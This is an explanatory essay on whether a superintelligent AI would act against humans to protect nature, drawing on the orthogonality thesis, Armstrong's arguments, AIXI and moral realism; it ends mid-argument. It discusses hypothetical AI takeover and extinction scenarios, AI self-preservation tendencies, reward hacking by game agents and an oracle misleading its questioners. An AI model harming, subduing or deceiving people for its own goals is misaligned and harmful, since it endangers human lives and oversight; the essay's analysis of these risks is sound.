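# Would a Highly Intelligent AI Treat Humans as a Threat to Nature? Intelligence, Final Goals and the Orthogonality Thesis

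## What does it mean to say that an AI would see humans as a threat to nature?

The claim that an advanced artificial intelligence would turn against humanity to protect the planet appears in opinion essays, interviews and science fiction. The argument is usually that people are destroying the living world, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice this and act against them. It is also common to expect the opposite, that such a machine would be wise as well as intelligent and would come to share human values. Both expectations assume that what a system wants follows from how intelligent it is. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis deny this, holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something that a system wants for its own sake.

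People who claim that an AI would see humans as a threat to nature are imagining quite different machines, so the claim needs clarifying before we can apply the orthogonality thesis to it.

### Three routes to a hostile machine

Zoltan Istvan, who writes on transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology), imagines an AI that becomes hostile on its own. His Merion West article *Could AI Become Angry at Humans for Causing Environmental Destruction?* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with humans, would ask whether humans are good stewards of the planet and quickly conclude that they are not. He cites the roughly 92 billion land animals that people eat each year and the 40 square miles of tropical rainforest they cut down each day. He leaves open how the AGI would respond. It might offer technological fixes, curb the human appetite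 for more, go on strike, or consider something more extreme.

In Istvan's story, the machine cares about forests without being programmed to, because AGI, "similar to any intelligent person, would prefer a stable, biodiverse planet". Most of the argument depends on that claim, which is an assertion. Istvan notes that sceptics think a machine has little need for nature. He replies by comparing the machine to a person and adding that a healthy planet would have more renewable resources for it to use.

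In a more ordinary case, somebody could tell a system to protect the environment, and the system could choose to harm people as a means of doing so. Its concern for nature would come from its designers, whose instruction names one thing they care about and omits the others, as in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's often-repeated example of a system in charge of the climate. Such a system need not disapprove of people to harm them.

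Elon Musk described a third possibility on *The Joe Rogan Experience* podcast in October 2023, just before a British government summit on AI safety. According to Oman Observer's *Musk warns of AI posing existential risk if it were 'anti-human'* (2023), he said that some environmentalists are "extinctionists" who regard humanity as a plague, and that if such people programmed an AI, its "utility function will be the extinction of humanity". His example was Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Knight thinks the best thing people can do for the planet is to stop having children, but the idea of a machine that would "engineer that outcome" is Musk's. Musk also worried that programmers might give an AI the same aim "implicitly", by accident, though he thought a good outcome was the most likely one.

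Films mix these cases. The machines in *The Terminator*, which Istvan mentions, fight people for reasons unrelated to the environment, while a computer program in *The Matrix* compares humanity to a virus.

These differences affect what anyone could do about the danger. Better instructions would help with a badly worded goal but wouldn't stop a saboteur. If Istvan is right, even good instructions from trustworthy programmers might not be enough, because the machine would form its own view of humanity regardless. His claim is therefore the most ambitious of the three and depends most on what intelligence is.

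### Agents, intelligence and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A driver circling the block for a parking space is an agent. So is a chess program, which picks moves that lead towards checkmate and away from defeat. The definition does not require consciousness or feeling.

Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than everyday use, which often includes good judgement about what is worth doing. A better satellite navigation device, for example, finds faster routes and foresees more traffic jams, but it does not pick better destinations. This skill and good judgement may still go together in a sufficiently capable mind, and the definition leaves that question open.

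A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Chess programs have outplayed every human at chess for years, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, engineering, business and persuasion too.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Suppose two neighbours look after the same pond, one out of love for it and the other because he farms fish there and dirty water kills them. On most days, nobody watching could tell their motives apart. But when a supplier offers the fish farmer cheap indoor tanks, he no longer needs the pond and lets it silt up.

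The last term is the one Musk used. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to arriving early, 7 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The motorway gets her there early six times in ten and late the other four, while the back road always gets her there on time. To compare the routes she multiplies each number by its chance and adds up the results:

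- motorway: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- back road: 1 × 7 = 7

She takes the back road. Few people calculate like this, and an AI system need not store such numbers either. Often the function is only a compact description of what an agent consistently chooses. In this example, the commuter's numbers depend only on arrival time, so fuel, noise and the safety of cyclists on the back road do not affect her choice. An agent that really followed such a function would give up any amount of what the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes.

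### The five steps

With these terms in hand, the claim that an AI would act against humans to protect nature comes apart into five steps:

1. The system learns that humans damage ecosystems.
2. It values those ecosystems for their own sake, or needs them for something else it wants.
3. It judges that removing or subduing people is the best means of protecting them.
4. Nothing else it values forbids this.
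5. It is able to do it.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if one were false, the system might still harm people for reasons unconnected with ecosystems. Musk's saboteur, for example, does not require most of the five, because a machine whose final goal is human extinction does not have to care about nature. The environmental motive in that case belongs to its programmers.

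The evidence for human damage is strong. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, estimated in *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’; Species Extinction Rates ‘Accelerating’* (2019) that around one million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. The estimate covers all of the world's roughly eight million species, most of them insects, for which the evidence is thinner. A direct count gives a smaller number but a similar picture. Of the 175,909 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed for its Red List of species at risk by July 2026, nearly 50,000 counted as threatened, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). The conservation organisation WWF tracks population sizes instead, and its *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) shows an average decline of 73% between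 1970 and 2022 in the monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. This figure is an average of proportional changes, though people often misread it as the share of animals lost, and about half of the populations in the index are stable or growing.

Any system that can read will find all this out, but what it does with the information depends on its goals. In response to the same figures, a conservationist raises money to buy forest, an insurer charges more for crop cover, and a timber trader may see a chance to profit from scarcity. A chess program with every biodiversity report in its memory would go on playing chess, because the reports would not change its goal.

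The IPBES experts who compiled the evidence, for example, described the losses as a direct threat to human well-being. They called for "transformative change" in technology, economies and values so that people could go on living from nature without using it up. They know the damage as well as anyone does, and they drew a conclusion in humanity's favour because they already cared about humanity. A system could count the same figures against people only if it already had a goal that put ecosystems above people or left people out.

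Istvan's argument for such a goal is inconsistent about why AGI would protect nature. The machine sounds like the neighbour who loves the pond when he compares it to an intelligent person who would prefer a biodiverse planet, but more like the fish farmer when he ends the Merion West essay by calling AGI a new apex predator "protecting its self-interest". If the concern is instrumental, it lasts only as long as the machine needs what ecosystems provide, and computers run on electricity and cooling rather than on pollinators. The scientist James Lovelock was more hopeful about how much such machines would need the living Earth. If the concern is final, the essay doesn't explain how the machine would acquire it.

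"Caring about nature" can mean different goals, some of which conflict. Istvan mentions the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has suggested that humans might reduce animal suffering by eliminating predation, through either the extinction of carnivores or genetic editing. A machine whose main goal was to reduce suffering might try to turn wolves into herbivores, and one that valued wild ecosystems would try to stop it.

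A system that values ecosystems would still have to conclude that getting rid of people is the best way to protect those ecosystems, and the record of damage does not establish that. The harm comes from particular activities. IPBES ranked changes in the use of land and sea first, then direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. It also found less severe decline on average in areas that Indigenous peoples and local communities hold or manage. People also repair some of the damage they cause. Nitnaware reported in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (December 2026) that the number of mature sei whales rose from about 15,000 to about 45,000 after most countries stopped hunting them in the 1970s, though the population may still be 50–70% below its 1956 level. The whales mainly needed people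 to stop harming them, but the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, needed active help. It had died out in the wild by the 1970s, and more than 1,200 mature animals live there today because people bred oryx in captivity and released them. If humans had suddenly disappeared before then, the oryx would have remained extinct in the wild.

Whether an AI that values nature would avoid harming people depends on what else it values. If its utility function counted only surviving species, it would value human lives only for their effect on that count. If the function also gave great weight to human lives, the same AI, with the same knowledge and skill, could choose to protect species through marine reserves and reintroduction schemes.

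That leaves ability, which is simplest to grant for the sake of argument. But in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, concluded with two colleagues that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to kill everyone. They considered only complete extinction and did not ask whether an AI would try to cause it, so they leave open how easily an AI could subdue people and what might lead it to do so.

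### Anger, disgust and other human motives

The anger in Istvan's title does much to make the claim vivid, but it is also the least supported part. Attributing anger to an AI is anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that are not human. People get angry at those who wrong them and feel disgust at filth, and they often imagine that an AI would feel both when it saw a polluted river. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) argues that people imagine machines rising up because they attribute to them human emotions and drives that machines do not have. The narrator of Growiec's (2025) short story *Agent 002* makes a similar point, mocking humans for inventing gods and aliens who always think like the humans of the day.

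Hopeful predictions rest on the same mistake. Istvan lists the view that AI will be grateful to its creators, but skill at planning doesn't imply gratitude any more than it implies anger. He makes a similar assumption in his own argument when he uses the phrase "any intelligent person". Intelligent people like living among trees and birds partly because they are animals that evolved among them, and a machine might match their intelligence without sharing that history.

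A machine could have a motive to hurt people even if it had no feelings, although some people reason otherwise. None of the five steps involves a feeling. Cashmore adds that an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation, much as living things can survive without consciously wanting to. An agent treats something as a threat if it predicts that the thing will make its preferred outcomes less likely and acts on that prediction. A chess program treats the opposing queen as a threat in this way, and takes it when it can, without any ill will.

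Large language models slightly complicate the warning against anthropomorphism. These AI systems are trained on very large amounts of human writing, which includes a good deal of anger and disgust at humanity, and they can produce similar statements on request. An angry sentence from such a model is weak evidence about its goals, just as an actor's lines are weak evidence about the actor's. But training on human writing could in principle also give a model human-like motives, and the accidental version of Musk's worry is plausible only if it can. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on the models themselves.

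## Can any level of intelligence go with any final goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph, and Bostrom pictures intelligence as one axis and final goals as the other. The thesis is that an agent could in principle exist at almost any point on this graph, combining more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi for ever, and one whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

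People who find these agents absurd often mean that the goals are absurd. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post about the book in which Bostrom restated the thesis, describes someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, while an economist would ask only whether the person's wants are consistent and whether they act on them. Bostrom's notion of intelligence is closer to the economist's, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent, in some richer sense of the word, could want to count grass or sand.

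### The exceptions

Bostrom says "more or less" because some points on the graph are empty. A very simple system may be unable to have a complex goal, because it would need memory to store the goal and processing power to use it in making decisions. Engraving a description of a thriving wetland on a thermostat's case would not give the thermostat that goal, because the thermostat could not use the description to decide anything. Bostrom also makes an exception for minds that can rewrite themselves, since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

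In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years to check what they were. He allows impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

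None of these exceptions rules out the goals that matter for the dispute about humans and nature. Protecting species, looking after people and making paperclips can all be final goals. None of them refers to the agent's intelligence or needs an enormously long description. The limit on memory applies mostly to weak systems, so a superintelligence could hold a wider range of goals than a thermostat.

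### One planner with different goals

Suppose a planner manages a disused steelworks and the farmland around it, and has money for one of three plans. The planner can expand the old paperclip workshop, plant trees on the farmland, or do some of both. For each plan, it predicts how many paperclips the site will make over ten years and how many hectares of forest will grow back.

| Plan | Predictions | Average paperclips | Average forest |
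|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 80% chance of 10 million paperclips, 20% chance of 2 million; no forest | 8.4 million | 0 ha |
| Plant | 1 million paperclips; 75% chance of 400 ha of forest, 25% chance of 100 ha | 1 million | 325 ha |
| Split | 5 million paperclips and 200 ha of forest for certain | 5 million | 200 ha |

The planner then chooses in the way the commuter chose between her two roads. It takes the plan *a* with the highest expected utility:

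EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the chance of that outcome under plan *a*, and U(o) is the number the utility function gives it. Σ means "add up over all the outcomes".

If U counts paperclips in millions, expanding scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, splitting scores 5 and planting scores 1, so the planner expands the workshop. If U counts hectares instead and nothing else changes, planting scores 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 100 = 325, splitting scores 200 and expanding scores 0, so the planner plants trees. If U gives one point for every million paperclips and one for every 50 hectares, the planner chooses splitting, which scores 5 + 4 = 9, against 8.4 for expanding and 7.5 for planting.

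The predictions are the same in all three cases because the goal enters the formula only through U. A planner whose goal is paperclips would predict the same rainfall and wire prices as one whose goal is forest.

More intelligence would give the planner better predictions or better plans to choose from. Suppose it learns that its wire supplier is close to bankruptcy, and lowers its estimate of the chance that expansion goes well from 80% to 20%. Expansion would then yield 3.6 million paperclips on average, so even the planner that counts only paperclips would prefer to split the money. It would plant 200 hectares of trees, but only because that plan yields more paperclips, much as the fish farmer looked after the pond for the sake of his fish.

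The example assumes the separation it illustrates. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory takes the independence of knowledge and values for granted, whereas evolved creatures learn what their survival requires. Even at the steelworks, a planner that cared only about paperclips would have little reason to work out how much forest would grow back, because an agent with limited time learns mostly what its goals make useful. Goals therefore affect what an agent learns, but this doesn't favour any particular goal. The paperclip planner would know more about wire and less about soil, and could still be excellent at making paperclips.

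### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong grants that the thesis is trivially true of an AI with a utility function that its programmers can swap. Neural networks and human beings have no such separate part, so he looks for an argument that covers them too. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the exceptions above. He needs to show this only for high intelligence, because anyone can make an agent less intelligent.

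He begins with intelligent scientists of very different character, such as the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton. His examples of evil include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society, partly in the name of wild nature. Kaczynski may be the nearest human equivalent of the machine that Istvan imagines, but hardly any other mathematicians have reached his conclusions. These cases are only suggestive, because all these people are human and share most of their basic drives.

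**Idealised agents.** Armstrong's argument proper starts with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts without information about which world it is in, so it considers every world a computer program could simulate and gives simpler worlds more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a world halves its starting weight. For example, one world might have a lever that gives a reward on every pull, and another might have a lever that gives a reward only on odd-numbered pulls. If the first world takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, AIXI starts by giving the first four times the weight. If the second pull gives no reward, AIXI rules out the first world.

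AIXI then looks ahead and acts so as to get the most reward on average across the worlds that fit its experience. In symbols, it follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where ν runs over all the computable worlds, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν.

The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong argues that a designer can attach a reward to any measurable goal, and AIXI will then pursue that goal better than any other agent could. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when one averages over all computable worlds with these weights, but another agent may do better in a particular world. For example, a manager who already knew the steelworks well could outperform AIXI there, at least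 at first.

AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer could carry out its calculations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a theory or definition more than an algorithm. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and since it is not itself computable, none of those worlds contains it. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world, although Genewein and colleagues describe a recent extension of the theory that deals with this.

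A different difficulty matters more for goals such as protecting forests. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, points out that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, can have goals only about its own sense data, such as the reward signal. If its reward depended on how green a satellite picture looked, painting a desert green would earn as much as planting trees. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since generalised AIXI so that it no longer needs a reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations. ("Continuous" means, roughly, that two histories that stay the same for long enough get nearly the same score.) The function still scores a record of what the agent did and saw, so anyone who wanted the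 agent to protect the forest itself would have to write a function that worked out the state of the forest from that record.

AIXI is still a counterexample to the claim that enough intelligence of any kind must lead to one particular goal. It does not show whether any agent that could physically exist would also be a counterexample.

**Physically possible agents.** Armstrong extends the argument from AIXI to the real world by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent given the job of designing an ordinary AI, one that could run on real hardware and would pursue the super-agent's own goal. The super-agent would be intelligent enough to produce the most effective design available. The super-agent could never exist, but the argument only needs the AI it designs to be physically possible.

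The thought experiment makes Armstrong's conclusion vivid, but it assumes that the super-agent would find a suitable design. If some unknown law prevented efficient physical minds from wanting paperclips, the search would fail. The super-agent might also find that the best real-world way to make paperclips was to use a machine with some other final goal, which made paperclips in exchange for something it wanted more.

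Armstrong supports that assumption by listing what a critic would have to believe. If the thesis fails for some goal G, no efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world. A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and so would an alien society. Neither training nor evolution could produce such an agent. Armstrong adds that even a rich human society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, because he counts the society as an agent.

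Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, but they hurt the critic's case less than the length of the list suggests. As he acknowledges, they all follow from the claim that no such agent can exist, so a critic who believes that will accept the rest. People who accept the conservation of energy likewise accept that a million years of effort would not produce a perpetual motion machine. The stronger objection is that physicists have repeatedly tested the conservation of energy, while nobody has comparable evidence for a law of nature that rules out intelligent paperclip makers.

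The claim about human society is the most persuasive one, because people clearly can organise themselves around strange goals when they can make money from it. The success of a paperclip company shows that great ability can serve the goal of making paperclips. But its workers and shareholders want the money, so a critic could still doubt that a mind which wanted paperclips for their own sake would keep that ability.

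**Agents that people could build.** Even if such agents are physically possible, people might be unable to make them. Armstrong responds by describing ways to build them. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI modelled on any of these people could share their goals. A designer could also turn an instrumental goal into a final one. People with a gun to their heads will work hard at tasks they care nothing about, without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong imagines a single program that combines a worker under this kind of threat with a simple monitor that punishes the worker whenever progress towards the goal slows.

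For superintelligence, he proposes starting with an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose the oracle is connected to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI uses the oracle to predict the result of each plan, then carries out the one that yields the most paperclips. Together the two systems act as a superintelligence with that goal. The combination works like the steelworks planner, except that the predictions and the utility function are in separate systems.

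A critic might answer that a system would have to acquire goals of its own to become so good at prediction, and that it would then mislead a questioner whose goals conflicted with them. Armstrong defines an oracle as a system that answers accurately, which rules out misleading answers. The critic may be right about how minds develop, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Existing AI systems offer some evidence for Armstrong's side. Engineers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns to do whatever earns reward. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, provided the rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its makers intended. But Dung considers it an open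 question whether a system could learn the very broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward. If only certain rewards can teach those abilities, a superintelligence trained this way could have only a limited range of goals.

Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He distinguishes two ways it might fail. There might be large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have, which he calls incompleteness. Or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence. His arguments count mainly against convergence, because it would mean that designers with unusual goals all failed to stop their creations from drifting towards the common ones, however hard they tried. He concedes that incompleteness is more plausible, but it would not show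 that every superintelligence would love humanity or nature.

### Four claims that share a name

Writers use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims. Taking a superintelligence that wants only paperclips as the example, they are:

1. Such an agent is logically possible.
2. People could build one.
3. Building one would be no harder than building a superintelligence with another goal.
4. People are likely to build one.

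Bostrom claims only that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, might not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to create the intelligence. Armstrong argues that such agents are possible and, less confidently, that people could build them.

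Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and do whatever research helped. Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, and that its mind need not be twisted or unusually complicated. No agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however large the payment.

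Yudkowsky also says the strong form would be refuted if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they were. Humans working for the aliens' money would not have that defect, so they could outperform the agent.

Yudkowsky's "no harder" refers to the thinking an agent must do to pursue its goal. Giving the agent that goal is a separate task for the people who build it, and the difficulty may vary a great deal from goal to goal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. In a comment under the online post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, one reader accepts the thesis in principle but calls the practical version obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier for humans to build than others. The reader and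 Yudkowsky could both be right, since they are describing different tasks.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another online post, makes a different argument against the strong form. It grants that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals directly favour intelligence and keeping options open will tend to win. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that a capable paperclip maker would also do science and keep its options open, because both lead to more paperclips, so it need not fall behind. Even if the post is right about which agents would survive, that gives no reason to think humans or forests would be safe. It argues that competition would favour intelligence itself, and explicitly offers no guarantee that the result would be compatible with humans.

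The chance that people will build agents with dangerous goals depends on who builds them and how. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first claims that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, and then that current methods can in practice produce an enormously wide variety of goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. The second claim may well be true, but it is about training methods, so AIXI and oracles are not evidence for it.

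Critics accuse some writers of treating a claim about what is possible as a claim about what is likely. Such a writer says that a superintelligence will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human life. When challenged, he defends the easier claim that such a mind is possible, then continues as if he had shown that it was likely. The word "orthogonal" makes this easier, because statisticians use it for quantities that are uncorrelated. If intelligence and goals were orthogonal in that sense, knowing how intelligent an agent was would tell people nothing about its goals, and none of the arguments above comes close to establishing this. Armstrong's wording is sometimes loose too. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have, which readers could easily take as a claim about probability.

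It is easy to make the same mistake when reasoning from the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky notes that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so a vast number of chances that at least one of them wants paperclips. This gives some support to the claim that such a mind is possible, though he admits that the argument would work for almost any property of a mind. It is very weak evidence about which minds people will make. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most printed books are readable, because authors do not choose letters at random. AI developers do not choose goals at random either, although they have much less control over the result than an author has over a page.

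*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* concludes that people should probably act as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophical objections are uncertain and the potential risks are large. That is reasonable advice about precautions, but it isn't an estimate of how probable a hostile machine is.

### No guarantee for people or for nature

Istvan's prediction that AGI would prefer a biodiverse planet is an example of what Armstrong calls convergence. If Istvan were right, a planner whose goal was to maximize paperclips would start valuing biodiversity once its predictions became accurate enough. Nothing in the formula for expected utility would cause this change. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who made a similar point by asking how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

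The hope that a superintelligence would be kind to people has the same weakness. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. The survival of whales and forests could be another example.

A superintelligence might still care about nature. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could aim to maximize hectares of natural land just as it could aim to maximize paperclips, and somebody might deliberately build one with the first goal. The thesis also allows a machine to become hostile in the other two ways, through a badly worded instruction or sabotage. If intelligence alone made machines benevolent, neither could produce a hostile superintelligence. A sufficiently intelligent machine would drop the goal that Musk's "extinctionist"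 programmers had given it.

The thesis also helps people who want a safe system. Yudkowsky regards it as a premise for concluding both that a nice AI is possible and that an AI will not decide to be nice by itself if its builders fail to make it nice. An AI that valued both people and forests could keep valuing people as it became more intelligent, but its builders would first have to make it value people.

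Istvan could reply that the planner's formula leaves something out, because an agent that truly understood what a forest was worth might want to protect it, whatever goal it had started with. The philosopher David Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, this reply fails, but Bostrom maintains that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

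## Would a more intelligent agent discover moral values and act on them?

The idea that understanding what is good makes an agent good goes back at least to Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly. People seem to expect something similar of machines. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, which found that people infer moral motives from machine intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated a hypothetical AI before and after reading about a breakthrough that made it more intelligent, and they rated it as more moral but also more dangerous afterward. The more capable AI systems in use today do tend to match human moral intuitions better. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers training them to do so, and note that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement.

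Someone who thinks that intelligence itself would make a machine moral needs an argument, which might run like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which ones.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is moved to do it, strongly enough to outweigh any other motive.
4. A superintelligence would therefore act morally.

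According to the moral-discovery argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinions or desires. It also assumes a strong version of motivational internalism, which is usually the view that a sincere moral judgement moves a person to some extent. The usual version is too weak for the argument because a machine that felt slightly reluctant to kill people might do it anyway.

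In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. To show that people would be safe, the argument also needs the premise that true morality is good for humans when AIs apply it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists this among the necessary premises and calls it folly to bet humanity's future on all of them being true.

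### Why the argument needs both realism and internalism

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all accept the same correct proof. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) sees a decent chance that humans and AIs would also agree about moral truths if these resemble mathematical ones. A realist can add that a machine might know moral truths without being able to observe them, since nobody has seen or touched a number, yet any machine able to outwit people would know a great deal of mathematics.

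The comparison between mathematics and morality is weaker than it looks. Mistakes in calculus would make a machine fail at almost anything it tried, so nearly every goal gives it a reason to correct them. But mistaken views about the worth of forests wouldn't make it any worse at making paperclips.

If realism is true and internalism false, the machine might discover that draining a wetland for a wire factory is wrong and drain it anyway, much as someone can know the rules of cricket without wanting to play. If internalism is true and realism false, the machine would act on its moral judgements, but no independent truth would make them correct. One machine might decide that wild ecosystems matter most and another that suffering does, and neither would be mistaken.

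In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise the same difficulty for human societies with superintelligent advisers. They think such societies are unlikely to agree on what is good and pursue it. If there is a moral truth, people who learn it may have little motivation to follow it. If there is none, ethics has many "free parameters" (a phrase from Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*), and people who reflect in different ways are unlikely to settle them the same way. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which kind of experience is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find little reassurance in present moral agreement, because much of it is instrumental. Two countries that want peace for the sake of trade may stop agreeing to keep it when the trade stops.

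Realism and internalism each have many defenders. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, around 27% of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The combination is therefore a minority view among these specialists, though a survey can't settle whether it is correct.

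### Can a belief move an agent by itself?

Hume's theory of motivation creates a problem for the argument. Consider three claims:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements necessarily move the people who make them.
- Beliefs never move anyone without the help of a separate desire.

Three claims are each plausible but very hard to reconcile: moral judgements are beliefs about facts, they motivate anyone who makes them, and, as Hume's theory holds, beliefs cannot motivate without a separate desire. *Metaethics* (Finlay, 2012) describes two of the ways to resolve the conflict. Externalists reject the second claim and say that a moral judgement moves only someone who has a relevant desire, such as the desire to do right. Other philosophers reject Hume's theory and say that some beliefs can motivate on their own. The argument that a more intelligent agent would discover moral values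 and act on them relies on the first two claims, so its defenders have to reject Hume's theory.

Suppose the planner at the steelworks comes to believe, correctly, that forest is worth more than paperclips. In the expected utility formula, a new belief can change only the probabilities, and this one does not change the forecasts for wire or rainfall. The utility function still counts paperclips, so the planner keeps expanding the workshop. The belief would change its plans if the planner also wanted to do whatever was right, but that desire would have to be in the utility function already. Many people seem to have such a desire, which could explain why moral knowledge appears to motivate them by itself.

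Hume's opponents can point to someone who sees a stranger drowning and jumps in at once. They say the belief that the stranger needs help is enough to explain the jump. A Humean will say that the rescuer already cared about people. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between them, because a Humean can always suppose that the rescuer already had a desire to help.

Externalists point to amoralists as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes them as apparently rational people who seem to make moral judgements but remain utterly indifferent to them. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists often cite psychopaths and people with depression. A depressed man, for example, may know he ought to visit his sick mother but feel no inclination to go.

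Internalists usually reply that amoralists are not making genuine moral judgements. They may be repeating other people's words, or lack a full grasp of what "ought" means. Dung points out that this reply makes internalism useless for predicting how machines will behave. A strong internalist can accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, because they can say that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Many internalists hold something weaker, for example that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

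A defender of the moral-discovery argument could say that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements because it would exceed humans at ethics as well as engineering. But if making a genuine moral judgement includes being motivated to act on it, this claim assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove. If discovering morality only means answering moral questions correctly, intelligence may well be enough, but the machine could give correct answers without being motivated to act on them.

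Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could survive if Hume was wrong.

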